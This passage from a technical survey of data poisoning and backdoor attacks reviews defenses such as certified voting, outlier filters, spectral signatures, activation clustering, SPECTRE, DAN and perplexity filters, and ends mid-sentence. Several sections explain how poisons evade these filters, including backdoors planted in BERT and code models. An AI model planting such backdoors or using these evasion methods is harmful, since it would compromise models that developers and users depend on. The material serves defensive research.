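But the permitted changes were tiny. Each image could move by a distance of at most 1. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), that allows one black pixel to turn white or several pixels to change more faintly. In a test on all ten digits without triggers, doubling the permitted distance made the certificate almost as weak as one from sampling alone. Rose and Oprea needed 10,000 classifiers for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, a set of small color pictures. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential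 Privacy* (2026) also certifies against combined changes to the training data and test input, using mathematics developed to limit what a model reveals about individuals' data. Its experiments use the same two image collections.

Certificates for text generation are newer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) describes a method that divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part, and has the models vote on the output. Changing one training example affects only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the winner has 400 votes and the runner-up has 100, an attacker who changes 149 or fewer examples cannot alter the result.

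Language models generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a change to any token can affect everything after it. Many changes are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker certify two properties. "Stability" means that the poison cannot change the output at all, and "validity" means that it cannot produce a particular harmful output.

The largest test trained an assistant to choose which software tool to use, splitting 50,000 training examples among 500 copies of a language model with about a billion parameters. In the median case, an attacker would have had to change at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to make the assistant choose a different tool. This certificate does not mean that the choice was right. The assistant picked the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics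 processor took 150 seconds per response, while one model took 0.3 seconds.

The guarantees were much weaker for training on human preferences between pairs of answers. Ghitu and Wicker used 20 models, so ten changed examples could in principle overturn even a unanimous vote. With simple voting and one of the three language models they tested, they certified that changing nine examples would not alter the first token for 46% of prompts. On average, half a token of the answer was guaranteed to stay the same. Ruling out a specific unsafe answer was easier, with guarantees extending about nine tokens on average.

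Voting worked much better against actual attacks than these guarantees suggest. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data, the most successful attack succeeded 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% on the group of 20. They did not treat adding a trigger to the prompt as a separate attacker capability, and they list triggered backdoors among the open problems.

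## Optimized poisons that stay within the filter's limits

A certified bound allows for an attacker who knows which filter the defender uses. Many published attacks on linear classifiers, however, ignored filtering and searched for the poison that would do the most damage to the learning algorithm. Such poison usually lies far from clean data, so outlier filters look effective when tested against it. Koh and colleagues instead computed poison that takes the filter into account. It got past a range of common filters and raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%.

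### Damage against detectability

In early 2018, two groups tested older attacks against simple outlier filters. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) studied attacks on linear classifiers that the literature calls "optimal" because they are designed to maximize error. The attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and only has to keep each feature within its valid range. Because this constraint is so loose, the poisoned points were quite different from genuine ones, and an outlier filter applied before training prevented much of the damage. The filter worked even on data with about as many features as training examples, where it is hard to estimate what normal data look like.

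Label flipping is a cruder attack, in which the attacker changes the labels of ordinary examples but not their features. It did less damage than the optimized poison to an unprotected classifier. But the flipped examples were much harder to detect, so label flipping did more damage once the filter was in place.

In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) explain why the optimized poison was so easy to catch. They repeated a 2015 attack by Huang Xiao and colleagues on methods that select which features a classifier should use. In a two-dimensional demonstration, the poisoned point moved to the edge of the permitted region, as it had in Biggio and colleagues' 2012 demonstration. Xiao and colleagues had set that edge arbitrarily. Pixel values have a fixed range, but the number of times a word appears in an email has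 no real upper limit, so researchers have to choose one.

If the edge lies well inside the clean data, the poison blends in but has little effect. An edge far outside the clean data allows great damage, but Frederickson and colleagues found that an "embarrassingly simple" outlier detector would catch the poison. They argue that poison has no effect once the defender removes it, so an attacker should take detectability into account and accept a less damaging point that survives.

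The attacker therefore has to trade damage against staying hidden. Outlier filters are very useful if the attacker must give up most of the damage to evade them. Koh and colleagues measured how much damage an attacker can still do while staying hidden.

### Five filters and a 3% attack

Their experiments, released in 2018 and published in a journal in 2022, used linear classifiers. The attacker could add poison equal to at most 3% of the clean data. The defender then discarded the 5% of each class with the highest anomaly scores and trained on the rest. In total, the defender discarded more examples than the attacker added, so a perfect score function could have removed most or all of the poison.

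Koh and colleagues tried five score functions. Two were the centroid-distance (sphere) and slab filters from the work on certified bounds. The other three were these:

- The loss filter trains a model on all the data, including any poison, and scores each example by its loss, which is high if the model fits the example badly.
- The singular-value decomposition (SVD) filter finds a small set of directions that accounts for most of the data, and scores each example by the length of the part that lies outside those directions.
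- The nearest-neighbor filter scores each example by its distance to its k-th nearest neighbor, where k is a small number.

Each of them can detect something that the centroid filters miss. A mislabeled example may be close to the centroid of its labeled class and still have a high loss. An email that combines words in a way no other email does may be an ordinary distance from the centroid, but much of it will lie outside the data's main directions. And if a class forms several separate groups, a point in the empty space between them may be near the centroid but far from any neighbor.

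None of this was enough on text, where 3% poison raised error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film reviews. Suya and colleagues call an attack effective if it adds more percentage points of error than the percentage of poison it uses, so these attacks were very effective by that standard.

Koh and colleagues report that the same filters defeat earlier attacks, which did not explicitly account for them, though "defeat" slightly overstates at least one result. The loss filter held one earlier attack to 10.0% error, still more than three times the spam classifier's error without poison. The gap between 10% and 24% gives a rough idea of how much an attacker can gain by planning for the filter.

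The attacks barely affected the classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, but the filters were probably only part of the reason. In Suya and colleagues' tests without any filter, attacks of this kind also had little effect on the same digits, and the choice of dataset usually mattered much more than the choice of attack. A developer who tests a filter only on data like these could easily conclude that it works even if it doesn't.

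### Why the filters missed the poison

Koh and colleagues identify two weaknesses in outlier filters. First, poisoned points that lie close together can make one another look normal, because the filter learns what is normal from data that include them.

The nearest-neighbor filter is the clearest example, because an attacker can evade it by placing poisoned points close together. Suppose the clean values are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the filter scores each value by the distance to its nearest neighbor. The clean values all score 1. One poisoned value of 20 scores 16, so the filter discards it. Two poisoned values of 20 each score 0, because each is the other's nearest neighbor, so the filter would discard clean values first. If the filter uses a more distant neighbor, the attacker only needs a larger group. Six identical points are enough for the fifth-nearest neighbor, and poisoning 3% of a 4,000-example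 dataset gives the attacker 120.

Something similar happens to the SVD filter. Suppose 100 clean examples of length 1 lie along 50 perpendicular directions, two in each, and the filter keeps the 50 directions with the largest sum of squared lengths. Each clean direction has a sum of 2. One poisoned example of length 1.2 in a new direction has a sum of only 1.44, so the filter leaves that direction out and the example gets the highest score. Three such examples in the same direction have a sum of 4.32. The filter then keeps their direction and drops a clean one, so the poisoned examples score 0 and the two clean examples in the dropped direction score 1.

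The loss filter is circular too, because the model that computes the scores has already been trained on the poison. A group of poisoned examples that all pull the model in the same direction may therefore have low loss.

The centroid and slab filters are harder to distort, because an average depends on every example in the class. Steinhardt and colleagues needed much more than 3% poison to move the centroids far enough to matter. But this stability is also the second weakness, because if the poison barely moves a filter's limits, an attacker who knows the clean data can predict them and keep every poisoned point inside them.

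A threshold set by percentage is especially predictable because a small amount of poison barely moves it. If a class has 1,000 clean examples and the filter discards the highest-scoring 5%, it removes 50. If an attacker adds 30 poisoned examples that all score below the cut-off, the filter removes 51 of the 1,030, all of them clean.

The certified bound depends on how much harm a poisoned point can do while staying within the filter's limits. Such points could do very little harm on the digits but a great deal on text, which has thousands of irrelevant words. A defender can tighten the threshold, but this discards more clean documents, including rare kinds that the classifier may need.

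The two weaknesses make it difficult to fix the filters by adjusting their sensitivity to the data. A small group of poisoned points can easily change a score that depends on a few nearby points, and an attacker can easily predict one that depends on the whole class. A defender could look for suspiciously tight groups, but genuine data also contain them, such as the nearly identical messages in a spam campaign.

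### Advantages the attacker had

The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data and the defense, again a worst case. Frederickson and colleagues justify such assumptions by arguing that security that relies on an attacker's ignorance has a poor record. Still, a filter that fails under these conditions might stop a less informed attacker.

Koh and colleagues found some evidence that the loss filter helps when the attacker misjudges how the defender trains the model. The filter's scores come from a trained model, so an attacker who is wrong about the training will also be wrong about the scores. The other four filters calculate their scores from the data alone, so keeping the training method secret would not hide their limits. This advantage of the loss filter is a reason to include one among a system's defenses, though the training setup may not stay secret.

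None of the filters could measure whether a poisoned document made sense, because the classifiers represent a document as a list of word counts and ignore word order. The attacker had to produce the right counts, but the words did not have to form sentences. A person who opened one of these documents might notice at once that it was nonsense, but few developers read 25,000 film reviews before training on them. Writing fluent text with the right counts would be harder, and the experiments did not measure how much damage an attacker could still do under that constraint.

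The attacker could also choose the labels. That is less realistic for spam than for film reviews, where the reviewer picks the rating.

### Similar results with neural networks

Poison can also blend in with clean data when the attack is targeted and the model is a neural network, unlike Koh and colleagues' indiscriminate attacks on linear classifiers. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) made small changes to correctly labeled training images so that a network would misclassify one chosen image. An outlier filter discarded 500 of the training images, of which 248 were poisoned; discarding the same number at random would be expected to remove 200 poisoned images.

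Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, found that even these counts can mislead, because many poisoned images contribute nothing to the attack. They took 500 poisoned images of the kind Geiping and colleagues had used and searched for the smallest subset with which the attack still succeeded. When the network was trained from scratch, the attack needed only 8% of the poison, or about 40 images. A different attack, Bullseye Polytope, needed around 90% of its poison when the network was pre-trained and only its last layer was trained on the poisoned data. A filter that removes half the poison could therefore stop an attack or leave it intact, depending on which half it removes.

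When Yang and colleagues dropped the examples with the highest loss during training, they removed more clean images than poisoned ones and could not eliminate the poisoned images that made the attack work. Filtering by gradient, which describes how training on an example would adjust the network's parameters, worked better. Early in training, the gradients of the effective poisoned images became unlike those of other images in their class and unlike one another. A defense that repeatedly dropped images with isolated gradients made several published attacks ineffective, with only a slight loss of accuracy.

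This is almost the opposite of what Koh and colleagues found, where the poison escaped detection by clustering. The results are compatible because the measurements and attacks were different. Poisoned images that look normal by loss may still be outliers by gradient. But an attacker who planned for the gradient defense might do better, since the attacks it stopped all predated it, just as the "optimal" attacks predated the 2018 tests in which outlier filters caught them.

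A survey by Cinà and colleagues lists a few kinds of attack that no sanitization method had mitigated as of 2022. One is indiscriminate poisoning in which the attacker keeps the labels correct and computes the features by taking the defender's training into account.

### Testing a filter against an attacker who knows it

*TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a newer filter, describes a recurring pattern in this research. A defense detects poison by some measurable feature, and a later attack suppresses that feature while keeping the poison's effect on training. The paper cites attacks that reduced the difference between clean and poisoned examples in a network's internal representations, and others that removed telltale frequency patterns from images.

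Some researchers now attack their own defenses before publishing them. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tests a filter for text summarization models that scores training examples by their influence on the model. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the filter found an average of 90.4% of the poisoned examples across nine models and six datasets. That fell to 73.8% when the researchers spread the poison evenly over the range of influence scores. This is a much smaller failure than the one on Enron, but a determined outsider might have pushed the figure lower than the filter's own designers did.

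The same paper pairs the filter with a second check, which alters sentences in a document and measures how fragile the model's summary is. This check still flagged the poisoned models when the filter was at its weakest. An attacker would have to evade two unrelated measurements at once, which is probably harder than evading either one. But the second check examines a finished model, so a developer can learn from it that the training data contained poison, but not which examples to remove.

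## Spectral signatures and activation clustering: outliers in learned representations

Most of the filters described so far score an example by its raw features, such as pixels or word counts. A backdoor trigger may change very few of these features, so a poisoned example can look ordinary. In 2018, two groups proposed measuring an example's learned representation instead, which is the list of numbers that encodes it at one layer of a trained network. Both methods train a network on the suspect data, poison included, and compare its representations of examples that share a label.

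### How training amplifies a trigger

Each picture in CIFAR-10 has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. A one-pixel trigger changes at most three of them. Two clean pictures of cats usually differ in nearly all 3,072, so the trigger is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

During training, a network's later layers tend to strengthen whatever helps to predict the label. If almost every training picture with a brown pixel in a certain place is labeled "cat", that pixel is a more reliable clue than ears or whiskers. Tran, Li and Mądry argue in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) that training therefore strengthens the trigger's signal and moves the encodings of poisoned examples away from those of clean ones.

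"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" compared 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 pictures with 500 poisoned ones carrying the same label. In raw pixels, the two groups did not separate enough to filter. In a late layer of the network they separated clearly, but only along the right direction, and the overall lengths of the two groups' encodings still overlapped a great deal. The full method also failed on raw pixels, even without the random flips and shifts that move a trigger around during training.

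This approach can find a backdoor only after a network has at least partly learned it. The defender therefore trains one network just to inspect the data, then another on the examples that remain after filtering. A backdoor too weak for the network to learn may leave no trace, but it also does little harm. Backdoors are difficult to catch when they work well enough to be useful to an attacker but leave only a faint trace.

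### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' filter works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each label, collect the representation R(x) of every training example with that label, taken from a late layer.
3. Calculate the average representation R̄ and subtract it from each one.
4. Find the direction v along which the centered representations vary most. This is their top singular vector.
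5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction: score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
6. Discard the examples with the highest scores, removing 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender expects.
7. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

Suppose a layer encodes each input as two numbers. Eight clean examples lie at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), two at each point, and two poisoned examples lie at (0, 5). The average is (0, 1). After centering, the squares of the first coordinates add up to 8 and those of the second to 48, so v points along the second axis. The poisoned examples score 16, and the clean ones score 0 or 4. A defender who allows for two poisoned examples discards three, which removes both poisoned examples and one clean one.

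Spectral signatures and the SVD filter that Koh and colleagues evaded both use singular value decomposition, but they score points in opposite ways. A group of poisoned points that creates the top direction escapes the SVD filter but gets the highest scores from spectral signatures. The main weakness of spectral signatures is that they give low scores to a smaller group that fails to create the top direction.

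The defender also has to guess the amount of poison and usually doesn't know which label the attacker chose. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures for each of ten labels, a defender who allows for 250 poisoned pictures discards 375 from every label. If 250 pictures are poisoned, at least 3,500 of the 3,750 discarded are clean, which is 7% of the clean data.

### How far apart the groups must be

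Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which this kind of filter works. Let μ_D be the average representation of the clean examples in a class and μ_W that of the poisoned ones. Let ε be the poisoned share of the whole class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The filter can separate the groups if

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

"Separate" here means that, for some cut-off along v, less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples fall short of it.

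The condition ensures that the gap between the groups dominates the variation in the data. Along the line joining the two groups' averages, the gap adds ε(1 − ε) times its square to the variance of the class. With 5% poison and a squared gap of 120σ², the added variance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 120σ², or 5.7σ². Neither group has variance above σ² in any direction, so the direction of greatest variance must lie close to the line between the averages.

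Less poison adds less variance, so the gap must be larger. At ε = 5%, the required gap is √120σ, or about 11σ. At 0.1%, or about five examples in a CIFAR-10 class, it is √6000σ, or about 77σ. These figures are for idealized populations. For a finite sample, the published version of the theorem replaces the 6 with a 10, which raises the gaps to about 14σ and 100σ, and it also requires enough examples for the number of dimensions.

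The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a poison that fails it may still be easy to find. In the ten-point illustration above, the poison makes up 20% of the class and lies 5σ from the clean average. The condition requires 5.5σ, but the filter caught both poisoned examples. For real images, the statistics that Tran and colleagues published for two of their attacks imply gaps of about 4σ and 5.6σ. The condition requires about 8σ at that poisoning rate, but the filter removed 493 of 500 poisoned images in one attack and all 500 in the other.

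The authors call their choice of constants somewhat arbitrary. The formula is more useful for showing how quickly the guarantee weakens as the poison becomes scarcer than for predicting where detection will fail.

### Results on CIFAR-10

In each of their attacks, Tran and colleagues took images from one class, added a small mark (a single pixel, an X or an L) and gave them the label of another class. The main results cover eight attacks, each run with 250 and with 500 poisoned images, which are 5% and 10% of the number of clean images in the target class.

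With 500 poisoned images, the filter missed at most seven. With 250, it caught them all in four of the eight attacks but missed 57 in the worst case. Filtering and retraining cut the attack success rate from between 74% and 99.9% to within about one percentage point of the rate at which a network trained on clean data made the same mistakes. Even where the filter missed 57 images, the success rate was only 2%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%, although the filter also removed some clean images.

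If a class contains several distinct kinds of image, the direction of greatest variation might separate those kinds from each other rather than the poisoned images from the clean ones. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class called "pets" and planted backdoors between pets and automobiles. The filter missed at most six poisoned images in any of 16 tests.

### Activation clustering

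*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from a similar idea. Suppose an attacker takes training images of stop signs with sticky notes on them and labels them as speed limit signs. The poisoned network gives these images the same label as real speed limit signs, but it does so because it detects the features of a stop sign together with the note, rather than the features of a speed limit sign. That difference should be visible in its activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input.

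Their method also begins by training a network on the untrusted data. The defender records the last hidden layer's activations for every training example and groups them by label. Because distances become less informative in high dimensions, the defender uses independent component analysis to compress each example's activations to about ten numbers. K-means then divides each class into two clusters by repeatedly assigning every example to the nearer of two centers and moving the centers, until the clusters stop changing.

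K-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether either is poison. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested three ways to decide.

The simplest way to spot a poisoned cluster is to compare cluster sizes. If no more than, say, 15% of a class can be poisoned, a cluster smaller than that is suspicious. Clean classes usually split fairly evenly, but some split 30/70. In one test, a poisoned class of warning signs split 29/71, so size alone could not have identified it.

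Another method uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters describe the data. The score was usually higher for poisoned classes. The warning signs were again an exception, scoring 0.09 with or without poison.

The most reliable method, exclusionary reclassification, retrains the network without the suspicious cluster and then uses it to classify the excluded examples. The defender divides the number classified as their training label by the number classified as the most common other label. If the cluster was clean, most examples should get their training label. Poisoned stop signs should instead be classified as stop signs, because the new network never learned the backdoor. The ratio was at most 0.13 for the poisoned clusters tested and at least 3.5 for the clean ones, so the suggested threshold of 1 separated them. The disadvantage is that the defender has to train another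 network.

In these experiments, clustering the activations correctly sorted 99.97% of MNIST examples into clean and poisoned at 10% poison, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. On traffic signs, with 15% or 33% of the target class poisoned, activation clustering sorted every example correctly. It also worked on mixed classes, such as one that combined the digits 7, 8 and 9.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues included a text test, which they called an initial exploration. They added a made-up signature, "travelerthehorse", to positive film reviews and labeled them negative. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the method again sorted every example correctly. The smaller cluster held 479 reviews, and a summary of its most typical words included the signature, along with "good" and "fun", which are odd words for negative reviews. The result shows that the method can work on text when the trigger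 is this obvious, but not whether it can detect triggers made of ordinary language.

The defender can delete the poison and retrain, or give it the correct labels and continue training. On a digit classifier with 33% poison, relabeling took 14 passes through the relabeled examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

The authors suggest that the clusters are so distinct because the poisoned examples really belong to another class. A good classifier has to encode stop signs and speed limit signs differently, even if an attacker mislabels a few of them, but it has no such reason to separate the varieties within a class. If so, the method may struggle when the poisoned examples carry correct labels. The poisoning rates were also high. On the traffic signs, the researchers could not plant a working backdoor with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, so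 they could not test the method at those rates there.

### SPECTRE and fainter traces

Smaller amounts of poison were much harder for both methods to filter out. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) tested both on CIFAR-10 against a one-pixel backdoor that made a network classify trucks as deer, and compared them with their own filter, also called SPECTRE. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining.

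| Poisoned images | No defense | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

Spectral signatures worked very well with 500 poisoned images but hardly at all with 250. With 125, the attack was more successful against either of the older filters than against no defense. Both filters removed mostly clean images of deer, so the remaining poisoned images made up a larger share of the class.

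The 250-image result is much worse than the results of Tran and colleagues, who caught most of the poison at that rate. Small differences in the trigger and the classes involved may matter a great deal when the poison's trace is almost too faint to detect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, a 2021 survey, also reports that poisoned and clean representations separate poorly under the single-pixel attack on CIFAR-10. The activation clustering figures need some caution because Hayase and colleagues specified which cluster the filter should use, but then removed a fixed number of randomly chosen examples from it. The original method judges and removes whole clusters.

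They attribute the failure of spectral signatures to the shape of the clean data. In the two-number illustration, suppose the first coordinates of the eight clean examples were 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1. Their squares would add up to 72, more than the 48 for the second coordinates, so v would switch to the first axis. Every clean example would then score 9 and every poisoned one 0. The poison would be as far from the clean average as before, but the filter would measure along the wrong direction and discard three clean examples.

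SPECTRE avoids this by whitening the data, which means rescaling it so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction. In the illustration, dividing the first coordinates by 3 would make the poison stand out again. But the defender doesn't know which examples are clean, and poison distorts the usual estimates of variation. SPECTRE therefore uses robust statistics, methods designed so that a small share of bad data cannot move an estimate very far.

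These estimates need a lot of data, but the experiments had only about 5,000 images per class, each represented by 4,096 numbers. So SPECTRE first reduces the representations to a much smaller number of dimensions, which it chooses automatically. After whitening, its score gives weight to several leading directions instead of relying only on the top one.

Hayase and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. With 250 one-pixel poisons, it caught 131 without whitening, 203 with ordinary whitening and 249 with robust whitening. The difference was greater for a trigger made of faint stripes, where the counts were 2, 105 and 248.

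SPECTRE reduced the attack success rate to 0.4% or less in all 15 tests with pixel and stripe triggers. Some of these attacks spread the trigger over several patterns to weaken the trace each one left. SPECTRE also identified the target class correctly whenever the original attack succeeded more than a third of the time, so a defender need not discard clean examples from every class. But the experiments used the true amount of poison to set how many examples to remove, which a real defender would have to estimate, and the attacks were not designed specifically to evade SPECTRE.

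### Poison with correct labels

Hayase and colleagues also tested poisoned images whose labels looked correct to a person. In one such attack, spectral signatures caught all 250 poisoned images, but it caught only one when the attacker used 125 and none when the attacker used 62. SPECTRE caught every poisoned image in all nine tests of this kind. But the training images in these attacks still contained a visible trigger, so the network could learn to encode it.

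In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020, first reported in 2019) tested spectral signatures on ten pairs of image categories, using poisoned images that had correct labels and no visible trigger. Each target class contained 800 clean images and 100 poisoned ones, and the filter discarded 135 of the 900.

It found no poisoned images in eight of the ten pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two. Discarding 135 images at random would remove 15 poisoned ones on average, so for most pairs the filter did worse than chance, even though the researchers had specified which class contained the poison. They attribute the failure to the lack of separation between the poisoned and clean images in the network's representations.

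The setup probably contributed to this. The network was pre-trained, and the main experiments trained only its final layer on the poisoned data, so the earlier layers, which produced the representations, could not learn to amplify the trigger. Many developers adapt pre-trained models this way, which makes the result relevant in practice, but it does not establish what would happen if the whole network were trained on the poison. Hayase and colleagues say future work should test this attack, and they did not report trying SPECTRE on it.

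### Choosing the settings for code models

Later researchers adapted spectral signatures to models that process program code, typically measuring ten directions instead of one. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) examined whether the usual settings work well. Their models summarize Python functions in plain English, and the planted behavior was to produce a fixed, reassuring summary.

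The attacks used three kinds of trigger, none of which changes what a program does. The first was the same piece of inactive code every time, the second was inactive code that varied, and the third adapted to the surrounding program. The researchers poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole dataset with each kind, which made nine attacks. With no defense, all nine succeeded every time. The researchers tried 28 settings of the filter against each attack, varying the number of directions, the model that supplied the representations and the share of data discarded. The table shows the attack success rate that remained after filtering.

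| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Usual setting | Best setting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% |
| Varied | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Varied | 5% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Varied | 10% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% |

Le and colleagues count the usual setting as suboptimal for six of the nine attacks, although both settings completely stopped one of those six. The improvement for the varied trigger at 5% is large, and a defender who had tried only the usual setting might have concluded that spectral signatures could not detect that trigger.

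The filter did worse against larger amounts of poison. This does not necessarily contradict the separation condition, because a filter can find most of the poison and still leave enough for an attack to succeed. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a filter that finds nine-tenths of the poison leaves an amount equal to about 1% of the original data, and 1% was enough for every attack to succeed when there was no filter.

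No setting was best in every case. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack success rate averaged 11% for settings with at least ten directions and 98% for those with three or fewer. The paper recommends fewer directions at higher poisoning rates, but the evidence for this is weak. At 5%, the averages were 76% with few directions and 82% with many, and at 10% they were 90% and 92%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the averages.

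A defender would therefore need to know the poisoning rate to choose the number of directions, but usually doesn't know it. Le and colleagues suggest checking whether the model performs suspiciously better on the defender's own test data than on published benchmarks, which was a sign of heavy poisoning in their experiments. This works only if the test data contain the same poison. Trying every setting doesn't solve the problem either, because measuring which one stops the trigger requires knowing the trigger, as the researchers who got the best results in the table did.

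In a smaller test on a more recent model, Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1% poison, increasing the number of directions from 10 to 50 reduced the success rate of the varied trigger from 100% to 50% and that of the adaptive trigger from 25% to 12.5%. The fixed trigger still succeeded every time. These percentages are all multiples of 12.5%, so the test may have used very few triggered inputs. With the usual setting, more than 99.95% of the data that survived the filter in the varied-trigger test was clean. The filter must therefore have removed roughly 95% of the poison, but the attack still worked.

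### Fluent triggers in text

*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022) applies representation distances to text classifiers, including some with a fluent trigger. Its method, DAN ("distance-based anomaly score"), screens inputs to a trained model rather than cleaning its training data. It suits someone who has downloaded a model that may contain a backdoor and has a small set of clean examples.

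The defender runs most of the clean examples through the model and, at each layer, calculates the average representation of each class and how the representations vary around it. The defender then measures a new input's distance from the nearest class average at each layer, adjusting for this variation much as whitening does. Distances at different layers are on different scales, so the defender uses the remaining clean examples to standardize them. The input's score is its largest standardized distance at any layer. In the experiments, the threshold rejected 5% of the clean examples that the model assigned to the attacker's target class.

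One trigger was an ordinary sentence, such as a remark about having watched a film with friends. The main tests used BERT, a pre-trained language model that developers often adapt for classification, on two collections of film reviews and one of tweets. DAN missed 0% to 0.27% of the inputs containing the sentence and wrongly rejected about 6% of clean ones. A perplexity filter missed 81% to 100% of the same triggered inputs.

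This is good evidence that fluent triggers don't always escape detection. The trigger sentence read normally, but BERT had learned to encode it in an unusual way, and DAN measured that encoding rather than the fluency of the text.

Detection depended heavily on the layer. On short film reviews, distances in the first five of BERT's 12 layers were no better than chance at distinguishing inputs with the trigger sentence from clean ones. In layers seven to eleven, a random triggered input was farther from the clean data than a random clean input more than 98% of the time. In the last layer, this fell to 75%. A version of DAN using only the last layer missed 89% of the triggered inputs. Activation clustering also uses only the last hidden layer, so it could miss a trigger that is obvious in earlier layers, though Chen, Yang and colleagues did not test it.

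DAN missed 4% of inputs with the fluent sentence on RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT, but 45% on DeBERTa, a newer model. The researchers also tested an attack designed to evade DAN, in which the attacker controls training and tries to make the model encode triggered and clean inputs alike. This attack raised the share of missed inputs on BERT from 0.27% to about 10%. The trigger remained detectable in some layers because the attack did not hide it in all of them at once.

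All of the fluent triggers were sentences repeated word for word. Chen, Yang and colleagues did not test triggers based on a style or sentence structure, which give the network no particular words to recognize. They also did not use the distances to remove poison from a training set. That would require the same clean examples, which spectral signatures and activation clustering do not need.

Filtering the data used to tune today's language models may be even harder. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poisoned tuning data survived eleven data-level defenses, including filters of this kind.

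## Perplexity filters and triggers made of ordinary language

A perplexity filter needs only the text and a pretrained language model, whereas a representation filter requires the defender to first train a network on the suspect data. The perplexity filter flags text that the language model rates as improbable, so it takes little compute to run and is good at finding meaningless tokens such as "cf". It does much worse when the trigger is a sentence structure, a style or a topic. In several published tests, the poisoned text was more fluent than the clean text.

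### What perplexity measures

A language model goes through a text from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of n words w₁ to wₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

where the sum covers all n words. (Real models work with tokens, which may be parts of words.) An equivalent method is to multiply the probabilities together, take the n-th root and divide 1 by the result.

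Suppose a model gives the four words of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. A text would get the same score if each word were chosen from four equally likely options.

If an attacker adds a meaningless token with a probability of 1/4,096 and the other probabilities stay the same, the product falls to 1/1,048,576. The perplexity is now the fifth root of 1,048,576, which is 16, so a single token has quadrupled it. In a 100-word text that starts with a perplexity of 4, the same token would raise it only to about 4.3, so a filter that scores whole texts is much better at spotting a stray token in a short text than in a long one.

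Perplexity also depends heavily on the model and the kind of text, so comparisons mean little unless they use the same model and similar text. In the tests below, ordinary sentences from film reviews averaged 224 under GPT-2, a 2019 language model that many of these filters use, while ordinary instructions to a chatbot scored about 19 under the newer LLaMA-3.1.

### Ranking whole training examples

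The simplest perplexity filter ranks all training examples by perplexity and discards those with the highest scores or gives them to a person to check. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, tried this on film review sentences to which they had added 50 poisoned examples. The poison made a classifier label negative sentences as positive if they contained a certain phrase, such as the title of a James Bond film.

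The trigger was ordinary language, but the training examples that planted it were optimized poisons and often contained phrases that were not fluent English. Those phrases should have made the poisoned examples easier for a perplexity filter to find. When the researchers ranked all 6,970 training sentences by GPT-2 perplexity, the top 622 contained only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones, averaged over three trigger phrases. A random selection of that size would contain four or five, so the ranking helped, but the top 622 still included about 34 clean sentences for every poisoned one.

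Wallace and colleagues attribute this partly to clean sentences that are complicated enough to have high perplexity themselves. One of their examples is "appropriately cynical social commentary aside, #9 never quite ignites". Film critics write many sentences like this, and a filter that discards them loses some of the more interesting training data.

Ranking examples by distance in a learned representation worked better for much of the poison and placed 42 of the 50 poisoned examples among the first 1,555. But that method measured the distance to inputs containing the trigger, so the defender would already have to know the trigger.

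### ONION: deleting one word at a time

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) looks for individual words that do not belong in a sentence. It was designed for test time and, like DAN, screens the inputs to a trained model, but it removes suspicious words instead of rejecting the whole input.

ONION works as follows:

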